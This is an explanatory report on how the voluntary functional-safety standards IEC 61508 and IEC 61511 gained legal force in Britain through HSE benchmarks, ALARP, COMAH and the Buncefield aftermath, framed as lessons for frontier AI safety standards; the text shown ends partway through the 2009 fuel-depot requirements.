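# How law and contract made IEC 61508 binding in process plants and machinery, and what could carry over to frontier AI

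## What IEC 61508 asks for, and what it means for a standard to be voluntary

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant or the interlock on a machine guard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, first published it between 1998 and 2000. It applies to any industry, and committees have since written narrower standards based on it for process plants, machinery, nuclear power and cars. No general law requires anyone to follow it, but in many countries a plant operator or machine builder who departs from it, or from their industry's version, takes a legal and commercial risk. Lawmakers, regulators, courts and buyers all helped create that risk. How they did so bears on the safety standards that governments and companies are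 now writing for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because most of those standards also start without legal force.

### Functional safety: a pressure trip on a vessel

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a steel vessel that separates gas from liquid as a running example, from the first hazard study through to design. An ordinary control system runs the vessel day to day by adjusting its outlet valves. If one of those valves closes when it should not, pressure builds and the vessel can burst. Designers therefore add a trip: a separate pressure sensor, a controller that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve that cuts off the inflow when the reading exceeds it.

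Every safety function of this kind has three parts, according to *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences* (Keswick, 2019): a sensor detects the danger, logic determines whether to act, and a final element acts on the process. A plant usually has many such functions, together called a safety instrumented system. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), a set of slides from the equipment maker Honeywell, places this system late in the sequence. The control system works first, then an alarm calls the operator, then the safety instrumented system trips automatically, with mechanical protection as its backup.

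Functional safety is the part of the vessel's safety that depends on the trip working when the pressure rises. In a basic guide to the standard, the IEC (2004) describes it as the part that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". Thicker steel would also make the vessel safer, but this is not functional safety because steel has no inputs. The guide gives the example of an electric motor, where a heat sensor that cuts the power is functional safety and heat-resistant insulation is not, although both protect against the same hazard.

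Engineers have to settle what such a function must do and how certain they need to be that it will do it. The guide's example is a machine with a spinning blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. The required certainty is called a safety integrity level (SIL) and ranges from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The function in this example needs SIL 2.

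### The safety lifecycle

Reliable sensors and valves do not guarantee that a plant will shut down safely. Wilson and Black (1997), in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*, describe a chemical reactor whose computer was programmed to increase the cooling water after an operator added catalyst, but to hold every setting and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. A fault occurred just after catalyst was added. The computer held the cooling at its low setting, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the open air through the relief valve. The computer had worked as specified, but the specification was wrong. Wilson and Black call this a systematic failure, as distinct from the random failure of a worn part, and they judge that most control system failures are systematic.

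Testing catches too few of these faults once software is involved. *Functional Safety in the Australian Offshore Petroleum Industry* (2011), a bulletin from NOPSA, then Australia's offshore safety regulator, gives the example of a program that only adds two 32-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs would take more than five hundred thousand years at a million tests a second. Testing only some of them can miss faults, because software that handles one input correctly may still mishandle the next. A bridge is easier to test, since one that holds ten tonnes will also hold five.

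IEC 61508 therefore regulates the work as well as the finished device. It divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, which come down to a few steps:

1. Study the equipment, find out what can go wrong, how often and how badly, and decide how much the risk has to fall.
2. Share out that reduction among the safeguards, and write down what each safety function must do and how reliably.
3. Design, build and install the system, then check on site that it does what the specification requires.
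4. Run it, test it at intervals for hidden faults, and compare its real failures with the assumptions of the design.
5. Before any modification, go back to whichever earlier step the change affects. Do the same before taking the system out of service.

For a plant owner, the fourth step is the longest, lasting 10 to 30 years and sometimes more, according to Lundteigen. Requirements for documentation, staff competence and independent assessment apply to all five steps. IEC 61511, the version for process plants, requires a senior person who had no part in the work under review to judge the system's safety at least once before start-up.

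Keswick points out that IEC 61511 lists hundreds of requirements without assigning them to any particular organisation, so every project has to divide the work for itself. A law or a contract has to establish who is responsible for each step. Safety lawyers use the term "duty-holder" for a person or company that has such a responsibility by law.

### Safety integrity levels, and one calculation

For a function that the plant needs less than once a year, as with most pressure trips, the scale's numerical measure is the average probability that the function will fail when needed.

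| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the frequency of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |

Functions that work more often or continuously, as many on machines do, have a parallel column that counts dangerous failures per hour.

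Suppose that the pressure in the vessel climbs past the limit once in ten years, a demand rate of 0.1 a year. Suppose also that the company will tolerate a burst no more often than 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. The vessel bursts only if a demand comes and the trip fails, so the burst frequency is the demand rate multiplied by the trip's failure probability. Turned round, this gives the most that the trip may fail:

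failure probability = tolerable frequency ÷ demand rate = 0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005

The trip may fail at most once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005. The function therefore needs SIL 2, which covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. Where several safeguards protect the same vessel, engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to credit each one in turn.

A function's SIL determines more than its target probability of failure. A SIL 3 function must also meet stricter rules than a SIL 1 function on spare hardware, software methods, procedures and tools. Lundteigen explains that the standard needs these rules as well as the probability target because the probability leaves out some kinds of failure, rests on uncertain data, and gives an engineer little help in choosing a software method. Most functions in process plants need SIL 1 or SIL 2. Keswick treats a SIL 4 result there as a sign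 that something is wrong with the risk target, the analysis or the plant's design, although railway signalling routinely uses SIL 4.

The input that matters most to a lawyer is the tolerable frequency, 0.0005. If it were ten times stricter, the same trip on the same vessel would need a failure probability of 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005, which is SIL 3. In practice the tolerable frequency usually comes from a target for deaths. An exercise in *Answers to Examples*, an appendix to a handbook on safety-critical systems, starts from a limit of one death in 100,000 years. It assumes that one failure in ten would kill someone, so one failure in 10,000 years is tolerable. With a demand once in 20 years, the protection may fail at most twice in 1,000 demands, which is again SIL 2.

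IEC 61508 does not set that target. Wilson and Black, who worked for the British safety regulator and for BP, wrote while the standard was still a draft that it set no risk targets because these depend on social, legal and policy questions that differ between countries. The draft of the next edition also does not select the levels needed for the risks of a particular sector, according to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, its page on the site of the British standards body BSI. A company could therefore start from a lax target, follow every step of the method and arrive at a low SIL. For the standard to bind anyone to a given degree of safety, the target has to come from a regulator, an industry guideline or the company's own policy.

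### The standards derived from it

IEC 61508 has seven parts. The first four contain the requirements, and the other three give guidance and worked methods that users may replace with others. The IEC classes the standard as a basic safety publication, so other IEC committees must draw on those four parts, wherever practicable, when they write standards for their own fields. Much of the standard's reach comes from this rule, since many engineers meet its ideas only in the version for their own industry.

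For process plants that version is IEC 61511. It condenses the four parts into one document of about 80 pages for the companies that design, own and run plants, and refers to IEC 61508 for much of the detail on hardware and software. Lundteigen calls IEC 61508 the manufacturer's standard and IEC 61511 the end user's. For example, a valve maker certifies a valve to IEC 61508, and an oil company follows IEC 61511 when it builds that valve into an automatic shutdown system. The American counterpart, ISA 84 from the International Society of Automation, began separately as S84.01 in 1996, and the society later aligned it with IEC 61511.

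Machine builders may choose between two standards. IEC 62061 derives directly from IEC 61508 and uses SILs; the IEC (2026) issued its current edition, 2.2, in March 2026. EN ISO 13849-1 is related to IEC 61508 but belongs to an older line of machinery standards, which builders already used widely when IEC 62061 was introduced. It also covers hydraulic and pneumatic controls, and it grades controls by performance level (PL), from PL a to PL e.

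The letters before a standard's number show who has adopted it. BS EN 61511 is IEC 61511 as adopted by the European and British standards bodies, and AS 61508 is IEC 61508 as adopted in Australia.

### The current edition and the next one

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, which the IEC (2010) published on 30 April 2010. The main part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017.

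A third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association, a British industry group that takes part in the revision. According to the IEC's catalogue (IEC, 2026), voting on the final drafts of the general and software parts closed on 13 November 2026, and both parts are still in development.

The revised general part has more detailed requirements on people's competence and new ones on the independence of those who check the work. The revised software part adds requirements on regression testing (repeating old tests after a change). The revision also covers some AI software. The draft on BSI's page sorts AI software into three classes, and covers class I on its own and class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III is, roughly, software for which nobody can yet name adequate safety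 techniques. The draft does not list it as covered, though the hardware that runs it can still carry a SIL.

### What "voluntary" means

A voluntary standard is a technical document approved by a recognised standards body. Its publication alone creates no legal duty to follow it, whether criminal, regulatory or civil. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade likewise defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory", and calls the mandatory kind a technical regulation.

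The requirements in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are conditions for claiming conformity. A company that makes no such claim, and owes conformity to nobody, breaks no rule by ignoring them. Both standards use the word "shall" repeatedly, and engineers call the first four parts of IEC 61508 mandatory, but in this context both words mean "required for conformity".

The duty behind a standard can be compulsory even when the standard is voluntary. Australian offshore law obliges operators to take all reasonably practicable steps to make a facility safe. NOPSA told operators that the functional safety standards were authoritative sources of good practice but "recommendations only", and allowed any other equally effective means. An operator that chose not to follow IEC 61511 still had to meet the duty, and might have to show inspectors that its own method did so. The same rules required each operator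 to list in its safety case, the written argument that a facility is safe, every standard it applied.

Whether a standard is mandatory or voluntary determines what an opponent has to prove against a firm. Breaking a mandatory rule is enough by itself, but if the firm departed from a voluntary standard, the opponent must also point to another rule or promise that gives the departure a consequence. This legal difference remains even when every alternative costs more than compliance, which is probably the daily situation of many firms and could make the word "voluntary" seem empty.

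Law or contract can supply that further step in five ways, and several of them can apply to the same plant at once.

- Naming it in a rule: a statute, regulation or permit orders compliance with the standard, so that departure breaches the rule and, for the people it covers, the standard stops being voluntary.
- Presuming compliance from it: the law states its own requirements in general terms and takes anyone who meets the standard to have met the requirements it covers, while anyone else has to prove compliance by another route.
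- Using it as a regulator's benchmark: inspectors judge a general legal duty against the standard, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls the "general benchmark of good practice", and a firm that departs from it has to satisfy them that its own measures are as good.
- Admitting it as evidence in court: a judge or jury may consider the standard when deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care, usually without treating either compliance or departure as conclusive.
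- Writing it into a contract: a buyer makes conformity a term of the deal, and a supplier who departs from the standard is liable to that buyer even if no public rule mentions it.

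## Britain: relevant good practice and the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

British law gives the operator of a chemical plant a broad duty to keep people safe and lets the operator choose the engineering. HSE, the safety regulator, enforces that duty and judges a plant's automatic trips against IEC 61511. Departing from the standard is not an offence, but if HSE prosecutes, the operator has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, which is hard when a recognised standard describes further measures the operator could have taken.

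### The general duties and the test in Edwards

Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to keep their employees safe, and section 3 requires them to protect everyone else whom their work may endanger. Section 6 covers firms that design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work. On the pressure vessel described earlier, section 2 protects the technician who works beside it, section 3 protects a visiting contractor and the people living beyond the fence, and section 6 applies to the firm that sold the pressure sensor. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, point out that criminal sanctions back all of these duties. Injured people must claim damages in a civil case, under separate rules.

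Each duty extends only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a fall in an underground roadway killed a miner. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and may leave the precaution out only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk. HSE usually writes "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and treats the two phrases as the same test.

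Neither the Act nor the case law specifies how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025), a note for inspectors of hazardous installations, gives a rough scale. Inspectors divide the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then compare the result with the value of preventing one death, which the note puts at about £1 million.

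Suppose the vessel bursts 0.0005 times a year, a burst would kill one person, and a second shut-off valve would make bursts ten times rarer. The valve costs £50,000 and the plant has 20 years left to run.

deaths prevented = (0.0005 − 0.00005) × 20 = 0.009

cost per death prevented = £50,000 ÷ 0.009 = about £5.6 million

The valve costs 5.6 times what it is worth on this measure. If the risk is close to the limit of what HSE will tolerate, an operator can refuse only when this ratio is at least 10, so the operator must fit the valve. If the risk is already close to "broadly acceptable", the threshold is at least 1 and possibly 2, so the operator could probably refuse. Between those points, inspectors use their judgement.

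The same note warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. With a tenfold error, the valve's factor could be anywhere between about 0.6 and 56. This is probably one reason inspectors prefer to compare a plant with a standard rather than argue about the calculations.

### Section 40 and the burden of proof

In most criminal trials, the prosecution must prove every part of the offence. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes an exception for duties limited by what is practicable or reasonably practicable. The accused must prove that it was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable, to do more than they did. According to a legal column in the trade magazine SHP (2023), lawyers begin with this section when clients ask after an accident whether they have met their duty.

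The rule was controversial from the start. Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament, records a question from an MP, Mr Skeet, who wanted the burden of proof moved to the prosecution in criminal cases. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty.

That answer assumes that a careful firm has its reasoning on file. For a safety trip, following IEC 61511 routinely produces much of that file: the hazard study, the required SIL, the calculation and the test results. A firm that used another method has to assemble equivalent evidence, perhaps years after the engineers who chose the design have left.

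### COMAH: "all measures necessary"

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) place further duties on operators, the people in control of sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The quantity determines whether a site is lower or upper tier. Upper-tier operators must also write a safety report demonstrating that they have the risk of a major accident under control.

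*Understanding COMAH* (2022), published by the COMAH Competent Authority, describes the central duty as taking all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to limit their consequences for people and the environment. The Competent Authority is the joint regulator, made up at most sites of HSE and the environmental agency for that part of Britain. Where people's safety is concerned, HSE's note on ALARP decisions treats the necessary measures as being in place if the risks are ALARP, even though "all measures necessary" sounds stricter than "reasonably practicable" because it leaves no obvious room for cost.

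Upper-tier operators must also review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner if new technical knowledge about safety emerges, according to SLR Consulting's *COMAH safety reports*. A new edition of IEC 61511 could plausibly count as such knowledge.

### How HSE turned a standard into a benchmark

HSE contributed to the standard long before adopting it as a benchmark. It issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines on programmable systems in 1987. According to Brazendale (1995), responses to those guidelines showed a demand for a general standard, which led to work on the draft of IEC 61508. A board paper from 2000, quoted in the 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Safety Systems* (2011), made IEC 61508 a "reference standard" for deciding whether a firm had reached a reasonably practicable level of safety. Each HSE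 division could decide how far to use it, depending on what standards its industries already had.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) sets out the general policy. It defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a firm applies them properly to a relevant case. These standards can come from HSE, a standards body such as the IEC, or a trade association, and some are unwritten. Before recognising a practice, HSE must be satisfied that it takes account of risk, cost and technical feasibility, favours removing a hazard over managing it by procedures, and has a clear scope.

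HSE expects firms to follow relevant good practice as a minimum, and for new plant this means current good practice. It may accept compliance as enough to show that some or all of the risk is ALARP, so the firm does not need a calculation like the one above. A firm may take a different approach, but HSE will then seek assurance that the risk is no greater than it would be under good practice.

In its *Guidance for retrospective application*, HSE "recognises BS IEC 61511 as relevant good practice" for safety functions that safety instrumented systems carry out in process plants. More recent guidance calls the standard BS EN 61511. For example, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* relies on it for trips in which a person has to respond to an alarm.

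"Good practice" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and HSE separates it from three other terms.

| Status | If a firm departs from it | If a firm follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, such as COMAH | The departure is itself an offence | The firm has met that duty |
| Approved Code of Practice | A court will find the firm at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way | Enough to comply, on the matters the code covers |
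| Relevant good practice, such as IEC 61511 | HSE seeks assurance that the risk is no greater | Often enough, though HSE may expect more |
| Best practice | No consequence if the firm still meets the legal minimum | The firm usually exceeds the legal minimum |

Section 17 of the 1974 Act gives an Approved Code of Practice special force in court, which IEC 61511 lacks. Section 40 already puts the burden of proof on the accused, so this difference matters less to a defendant than it appears to. But a firm that follows a code knows that it has complied on the points the code covers, whereas a firm that follows IEC 61511 can rely only on HSE's policy.

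The COMAH regulations and IEC 61511 also gained their status through different procedures. A minister made the regulations in March 2015 and laid them before Parliament a week later, while HSE recognised IEC 61511 in guidance for its own assessors. HSE can therefore keep up with new editions of the standard quickly, but it can also raise the minimum for a whole industry without a vote in Parliament.

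### What inspectors do with it

At an upper-tier site, the comparison usually begins with the operator's safety report. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* (C&I stands for control and instrumentation) tells the assessor to find out first whether the site has safety instrumented systems. If the operator reports none, the site may not need them, the operator may have omitted them, or the site may need them and lack them. In the last case, the assessor considers enforcement.

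If the site does have such systems, the report should list every safety function, link each to the hazard it guards against and name the standard used for the design. An operator who names a standard that HSE does not currently recognise must justify the choice. The assessor then looks at documents such as the hazard study, specification and test records for a few representative functions. HSE offers operators a fill-in model text, which notes that BS IEC 61511 is the preferred answer for the design standard. For maintenance and modification, operators make the required demonstration if they claim conformity with the relevant clause of the standard and can document it.

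According to HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)*, the assessment also helps the Competent Authority decide whether an operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". If the authority decides they are, it can stop the site from operating.

Inspectors also visit sites, and offshore they work from HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a 122-page guide with an appendix on instrumented protection. It gives benchmark standards and examples of failings, and helps inspectors rate the operator's performance and choose enforcement action. At COMAH sites, operators who disagree with a decision can use a challenge procedure that the regulator developed with industry, listed in HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides*.

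Formal enforcement comes in stages. An improvement notice orders a firm to put a breach right by a given date. A prohibition notice stops an activity that an inspector believes carries a risk of serious injury. Regulation 27 of the COMAH regulations applies the 1974 Act's rules on improvement notices, and the right to appeal against them, to COMAH. Before formal enforcement begins, according to the trade magazine PWE, the authority is likely to visit a company more often if it cannot demonstrate compliance, and the company spends more time and money proving that its systems work.

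One set of notices concerned functional safety. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, investigators looked at a type of switch that detects when a storage tank is too full. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) explains that a worker tests the switch by raising a lever, then has to return the lever and padlock it in place. Otherwise the switch may not work in normal use, even though it appeared to work in the test. HSE served improvement notices on the manufacturer, Cynergy3 Components, which had to alert known users and issue new instructions on setting, cleaning and maintaining the switches. The lifecycle in IEC 61508 is meant to prevent this kind of failure, which came from poor information about testing sound hardware. The alert does not mention the standard, so the notices are evidence that HSE enforces functional safety but only indirect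 evidence that it enforces IEC 61508.

Recent prosecutions over leaks come less close. A court fined Esso £1 million under section 3 in June 2026 for a leak that HSE's *Esso fined £1 million after major gas leak at Fawley refinery* (2026) traces to corrosion the company had known about for years. HSE's *Six-figure fine for ExxonMobil after five leaks of extremely flammable hydrocarbons* (2026) reports a £267,000 fine in August 2026 over insulated pipework that the company had failed to inspect properly. Cedrec (2021) records a £400,000 fine for Ineos after hot gas escaped at Grangemouth. The company was replacing an electronic control card at the time, but the fault lay in a pipe that should have withstood the sudden opening of a valve.

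Gordons LLP's *Oil and gas giant fined over violent propane release* (2026) describes the nearest case. A technician at a marine terminal accidentally pressed a button on a remote-control handset, releasing propane that gave a ship's engineer serious cold burns. HSE found that the company's operating procedure contradicted the equipment maker's guidance and that its process for managing changes was wholly inadequate. IEC 61511 has requirements on both operation and modification, but Gordons LLP bases its account on the unsafe system of work and names no standard.

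Esso, ExxonMobil and Ineos all pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide what was reasonably practicable. IEC 61511 seems to get most of its force in Britain from what inspectors ask for and operators agree to, and much less from court judgments.

### Plant older than the standard

Most process plants in Britain were built before the first parts of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, according to the 61508 Association's guidance on legacy systems. If HSE applied its minimum literally to all of them, thousands of working safety trips would have become unlawful the day the standard was published. The Association says the accepted position is that organisations don't have to replace or upgrade older systems just because the standard now exists, but should be able to show that their measures are adequate in the light of the standard and the law. It thinks that full retrospective application would cost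 a great deal, reduce risk very little and take scarce experts away from more useful work.

HSE's policy is close to this but puts more weight on the comparison. Operators of existing plant should compare it with current good practice, then adopt the missing measures so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that the result may fall short of what it expects of a new plant, and that a partial or alternative solution may be enough. It thinks every site that used other standards should at least review a sample of its trips against IEC 61511, and adds that about half of the standard's provisions concern management systems. An old plant can adopt many of those provisions without changing its hardware.

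So an operator may be able to keep the old relays, but will find it much harder to justify not reviewing them. If a company cannot show that its old control systems are suitable, HSE tells assessors to recommend that it apply the relevant parts of IEC 61511 retrospectively, as a matter for further inspection or enforcement. Past approval gives limited protection because the duty is continuous, and measures that were not practicable when the plant was built can become practicable as technology improves or gets cheaper.

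Applying the standard to an old plant need not multiply the number of trips to maintain, though many fear it will. Singh and Baggaley (2016), in *Implementing Functional Safety on Ageing Installations Offshore*, describe an older North Sea installation whose shutdown systems contained about 800 functions. Their team reviewed roughly 6,000 entries from earlier hazard studies, many of them out of date because operating pressures had fallen. About 600 entries needed layer of protection analysis, and in the end only 55 functions qualified as safety instrumented functions. Singh and Baggaley worked for DNV GL, which sells such reviews, and other installations may do less well.

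### A company's own standard

Large companies often have their own engineering standards. HSE accepts that in certain cases such a document can count as an "equivalent standard", and notes that the company may have based it on IEC 61511, IEC 61508 or another recognised international standard. The test is again whether the risk is any greater.

For random failures of hardware, that test is fairly easy to apply. Suppose that a company's rules call for a proof test of the vessel's trip every two years, and that its records show dangerous hidden failures at a rate of 0.004 a year. Such failures accumulate between tests, as HSE explains in its guidance on proof testing. For a simple trip the average probability of failure is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the test interval:

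0.004 × 2 ÷ 2 = 0.004

The vessel needed 0.005 or better, so the company's own rule passes on this count.

The comparison is harder for the rest of IEC 61511, which requires independent assessment, competent staff and control over software changes to catch mistakes that failure rates do not show. A company without an independent assessor has to show that something else would catch the same mistakes, and it cannot prove this with a number. The safest course is probably to copy these requirements into the company standard. Companies are legally free to use another method, but this freedom is most useful for hardware and testing.

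### When meeting the standard is not enough

A company can follow IEC 61511 in full and still break the law. HSE gives the example of a site where one event could harm many people and the good practice does not fully cover the circumstances. The operator must comply with the good practice as far as it applies, then consider what else would reduce the risk and do whatever is reasonably practicable. HSE also warns its inspectors that most guidance for onshore industries deals inadequately with risks to the public.

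IEC 61511 deliberately leaves the tolerable frequency of an accident to be set elsewhere. The note on ALARP decisions proposes a limit for the worst accidents, treating one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than one in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

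If a burst of the vessel could kill 50 people instead of one, the earlier target of 0.0005 a year would exceed that limit, which is 0.0002 a year, however carefully the company had followed the standard. With a demand on the trip once in ten years, the trip would need a failure probability of no more than 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002, which is still SIL 2. But the risk becomes broadly acceptable only at a frequency a hundred times lower. To achieve that alone, the trip would need a failure probability of 0.00002, which is SIL 4, a warning sign in a process plant. Between those two frequencies, the operator has to keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements. In practice the requirement is stricter, because the limit applies to the whole industrial activity and one vessel can use up only part of it.

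The improvement may not involve instruments. For excess pressure offshore, HSE prefers vessels and pipes strong enough to hold the highest pressure they could meet, then relief valves that can take the full flow, and last a high-integrity instrumented trip. An operator with a flawless SIL 3 trip may therefore still have to explain why it did not use thicker steel. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019) says that engineers in its own industry often design a plant that is not safe enough and then calculate which trips will make up the difference, and it questions whether this approach could itself be ALARP. In the foreword, the association's chair complains that companies typically treat ALARP as a "tick-box" exercise at the end of a project.

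### The complaint of 2002: a "de facto regulation"

Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reports that many delegates at a seminar in Rugby were worried about how HSE was using IEC 61508. One objected that some inspectors seemed to treat it as a "de facto regulation", although it was neither a regulation nor a code of best practice. Some also seemed to apply it to installations they had already accepted as safe, particularly relay systems. The concern about relays makes sense because HSE's earlier guidelines dealt with programmable systems, while the new standard covered all electrical ones.

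Felix Redmill of Newcastle University, who ran training courses on the standard, replied that HSE did not demand that firms use the standard and gave no particular credit to those that said they did. But using it might help persuade inspectors that a firm valued best practice.

Redmill was right about the law. HSE has always left room for other methods, and it labels its model text for safety reports as guidance. But the reply understated the credit given for using the standard, at least as a description of what followed. HSE's board had already made IEC 61508 its reference standard, and under later guidance for assessors, documented conformity with IEC 61511 is enough for whole topics in a safety report. Perhaps Redmill meant only that a bare claim to use the standard earns no credit, which is still true. The phrase "best practice" also understated the standard's position. HSE uses "best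 practice" to mean practice above the legal minimum, and within a year its written policy made relevant good practice the minimum.

The delegate's description of the effect was fair for new plant. An operator could refuse the standard only by proving that something else was as good, and few would find that cheaper. Whether the complaint about older plant was justified depends on what the inspectors had asked for. HSE's policy supports an inspector who asks the owner of a relay system to compare it with the standard and fix what is reasonably practicable, but not one who demands a replacement merely because the standard is new. The word "some" in the complaint also suggests uneven treatment, which HSE has not entirely removed. On a page updated in January 2025, HSE warns companies that its offshore and machinery inspectors may use different benchmarks from those who inspect chemical sites.

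## Buncefield: how an accident turned a general benchmark into specific demands

IEC 61511 has no special rules for petrol tanks. In 2005, a British fuel depot that wanted to follow it had to work out for itself whether a tank needed a trip against overfilling, how reliable that trip had to be, and whether a person could form part of it. That December, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, and the vapour exploded. Four years later, the legal duty was the same, but depots with large petrol tanks now had a minimum SIL to meet, a preferred design, and a deadline for agreeing a plan with the regulator.

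### What failed on the night

Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011). The regulators held back this account of the accident's causes until the criminal cases were over. The tank had two defences against overfilling. A gauge showed the level on a control room screen and could set off three alarms. If the petrol rose past those alarm levels, an independent high-level switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

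At 03:05 on Sunday the gauge stuck. The screen kept showing a level below all three alarm points, so no alarm sounded. Staff were used to filling tanks until an alarm prompted them. The switch did not work either. At 05:37 petrol started to spill from vents in the roof. The air was still, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by 06:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm. This started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion.

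The accident injured over 40 people but killed nobody. It happened at a weekend, when the neighbouring industrial estate was much quieter than on a weekday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Fuel and firefighting foam leaked through the walls that should have contained them, and pollutants entered the chalk beneath the site, which supplies drinking water. When the regulators wrote in 2011, the contamination had not affected the drinking water, but they could not rule out that it would later.

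The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned from maintenance at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always log the fault. Motherwell Control Systems, the firm that maintained the gauge, never properly identified the cause.

The switch on Tank 912 was of the type described earlier, whose test lever staff have to padlock in place after each test, but the padlock was missing. Lowering the lever was useful only on tanks where the switch detected a low level. On Tank 912 it served no purpose and disabled the switch. TAV Engineering, which designed and made the switch, did not make the padlock's purpose clear to its customers. Motherwell, which also installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The lever could therefore stay in the disabling position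 or drop into it after a proof test, leaving the kind of hidden fault that the test is meant to find.

IEC 61511 has requirements for most of this, including the control of changes and the investigation of failures. The depot's own safety report also called for a formal review whenever anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when Motherwell fitted the new switch in July 2004. A contractor had written the report, and the board of Hertfordshire Oil Storage, the joint venture of Total and Chevron that was legally the operator, never scrutinised it. The company had no employees, and its board met twice a year. Inspectors start from the safety report, but if it does not describe the site, they learn little by comparing it with a good standard.

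### From recommendations to a minimum

The regulators sent a safety alert to about 1,100 major-hazard operators in February 2006 and visited all 108 depots that stored large quantities of fuel. They also formed a task group with the industry's trade associations. Meanwhile the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, led by Lord Newton, a former cabinet minister, supervised the investigation. In March 2007 the board published its 25 *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*.

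Under Recommendation 1, the regulator and the depots were to agree a common method for setting the SIL of overfill protection, based on the principles in Part 3 of BS EN 61511. Several inconsistent methods were already in use. The agreed method had to take account of people living nearby, how busy the depot was, how reliable tank gauges really are, and how closely staff watched the filling. Operators would then have to show in their safety reports that they had applied it.

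Recommendation 3 went further than the standard by calling for overfill protection that is automatic and is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. BS EN 61511 allows a safety function to include a person, who might hear an alarm and close a valve. The Board objected that the gauge also depends on people, so a single distraction in the control room could defeat both defences. It thought this was very hard to quantify but probably critical to the likelihood of a spill. A calculation that left it out could understate the risk, and the Board preferred to set a rule. It also cited an American operator's finding of one overfill in every 3,300 filling operations.

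The Board had no power to make law and did not ask for any. It expected the regulator to treat its recommendations as the minimum necessary to comply with existing law, and to propose changes to that law only if it proved too weak. The Board did not carry out detailed cost-benefit assessments where it thought the need self-evident. It considered the costs reasonable in most cases and the benefits of preventing another Buncefield "beyond argument". An operator could still argue that the cost of an automatic trip was grossly disproportionate to the risk, but would now be contradicting the published view of the Board, which had supervised the official investigation.

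The task group's final report, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, followed in July 2007. Under it, depots should already have assessed the SIL of their overfill protection by the end of June, and had until the end of November to make the improvements needed to reach it. The group had not yet demanded automatic protection, as the Board pointed out.

A larger body, the Process Safety Leadership Group, took over in September 2007, with trade unions and the chemical industry's association among its members. Its December 2009 report, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), replaced the earlier report of the same title. The group's chairman, Tony Traynor, wrote that industry and regulator would get better results faster by finding solutions together than through a prescriptive approach. Working together probably also made the guidance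 harder for a depot to resist, since its own trade association had helped write it.

### What the 2009 report requires of a petrol tank

The strictest demands apply to upright, unrefrigerated petrol tanks above ground, with walls more than 5 metres high, that fill faster than 100 cubic metres an hour. For these tanks, HSE's 2009 report sets the following requirements:

- The tank should have a high-integrity overfill prevention system that complies with BS EN 61511-1 and reaches at least SIL 1.
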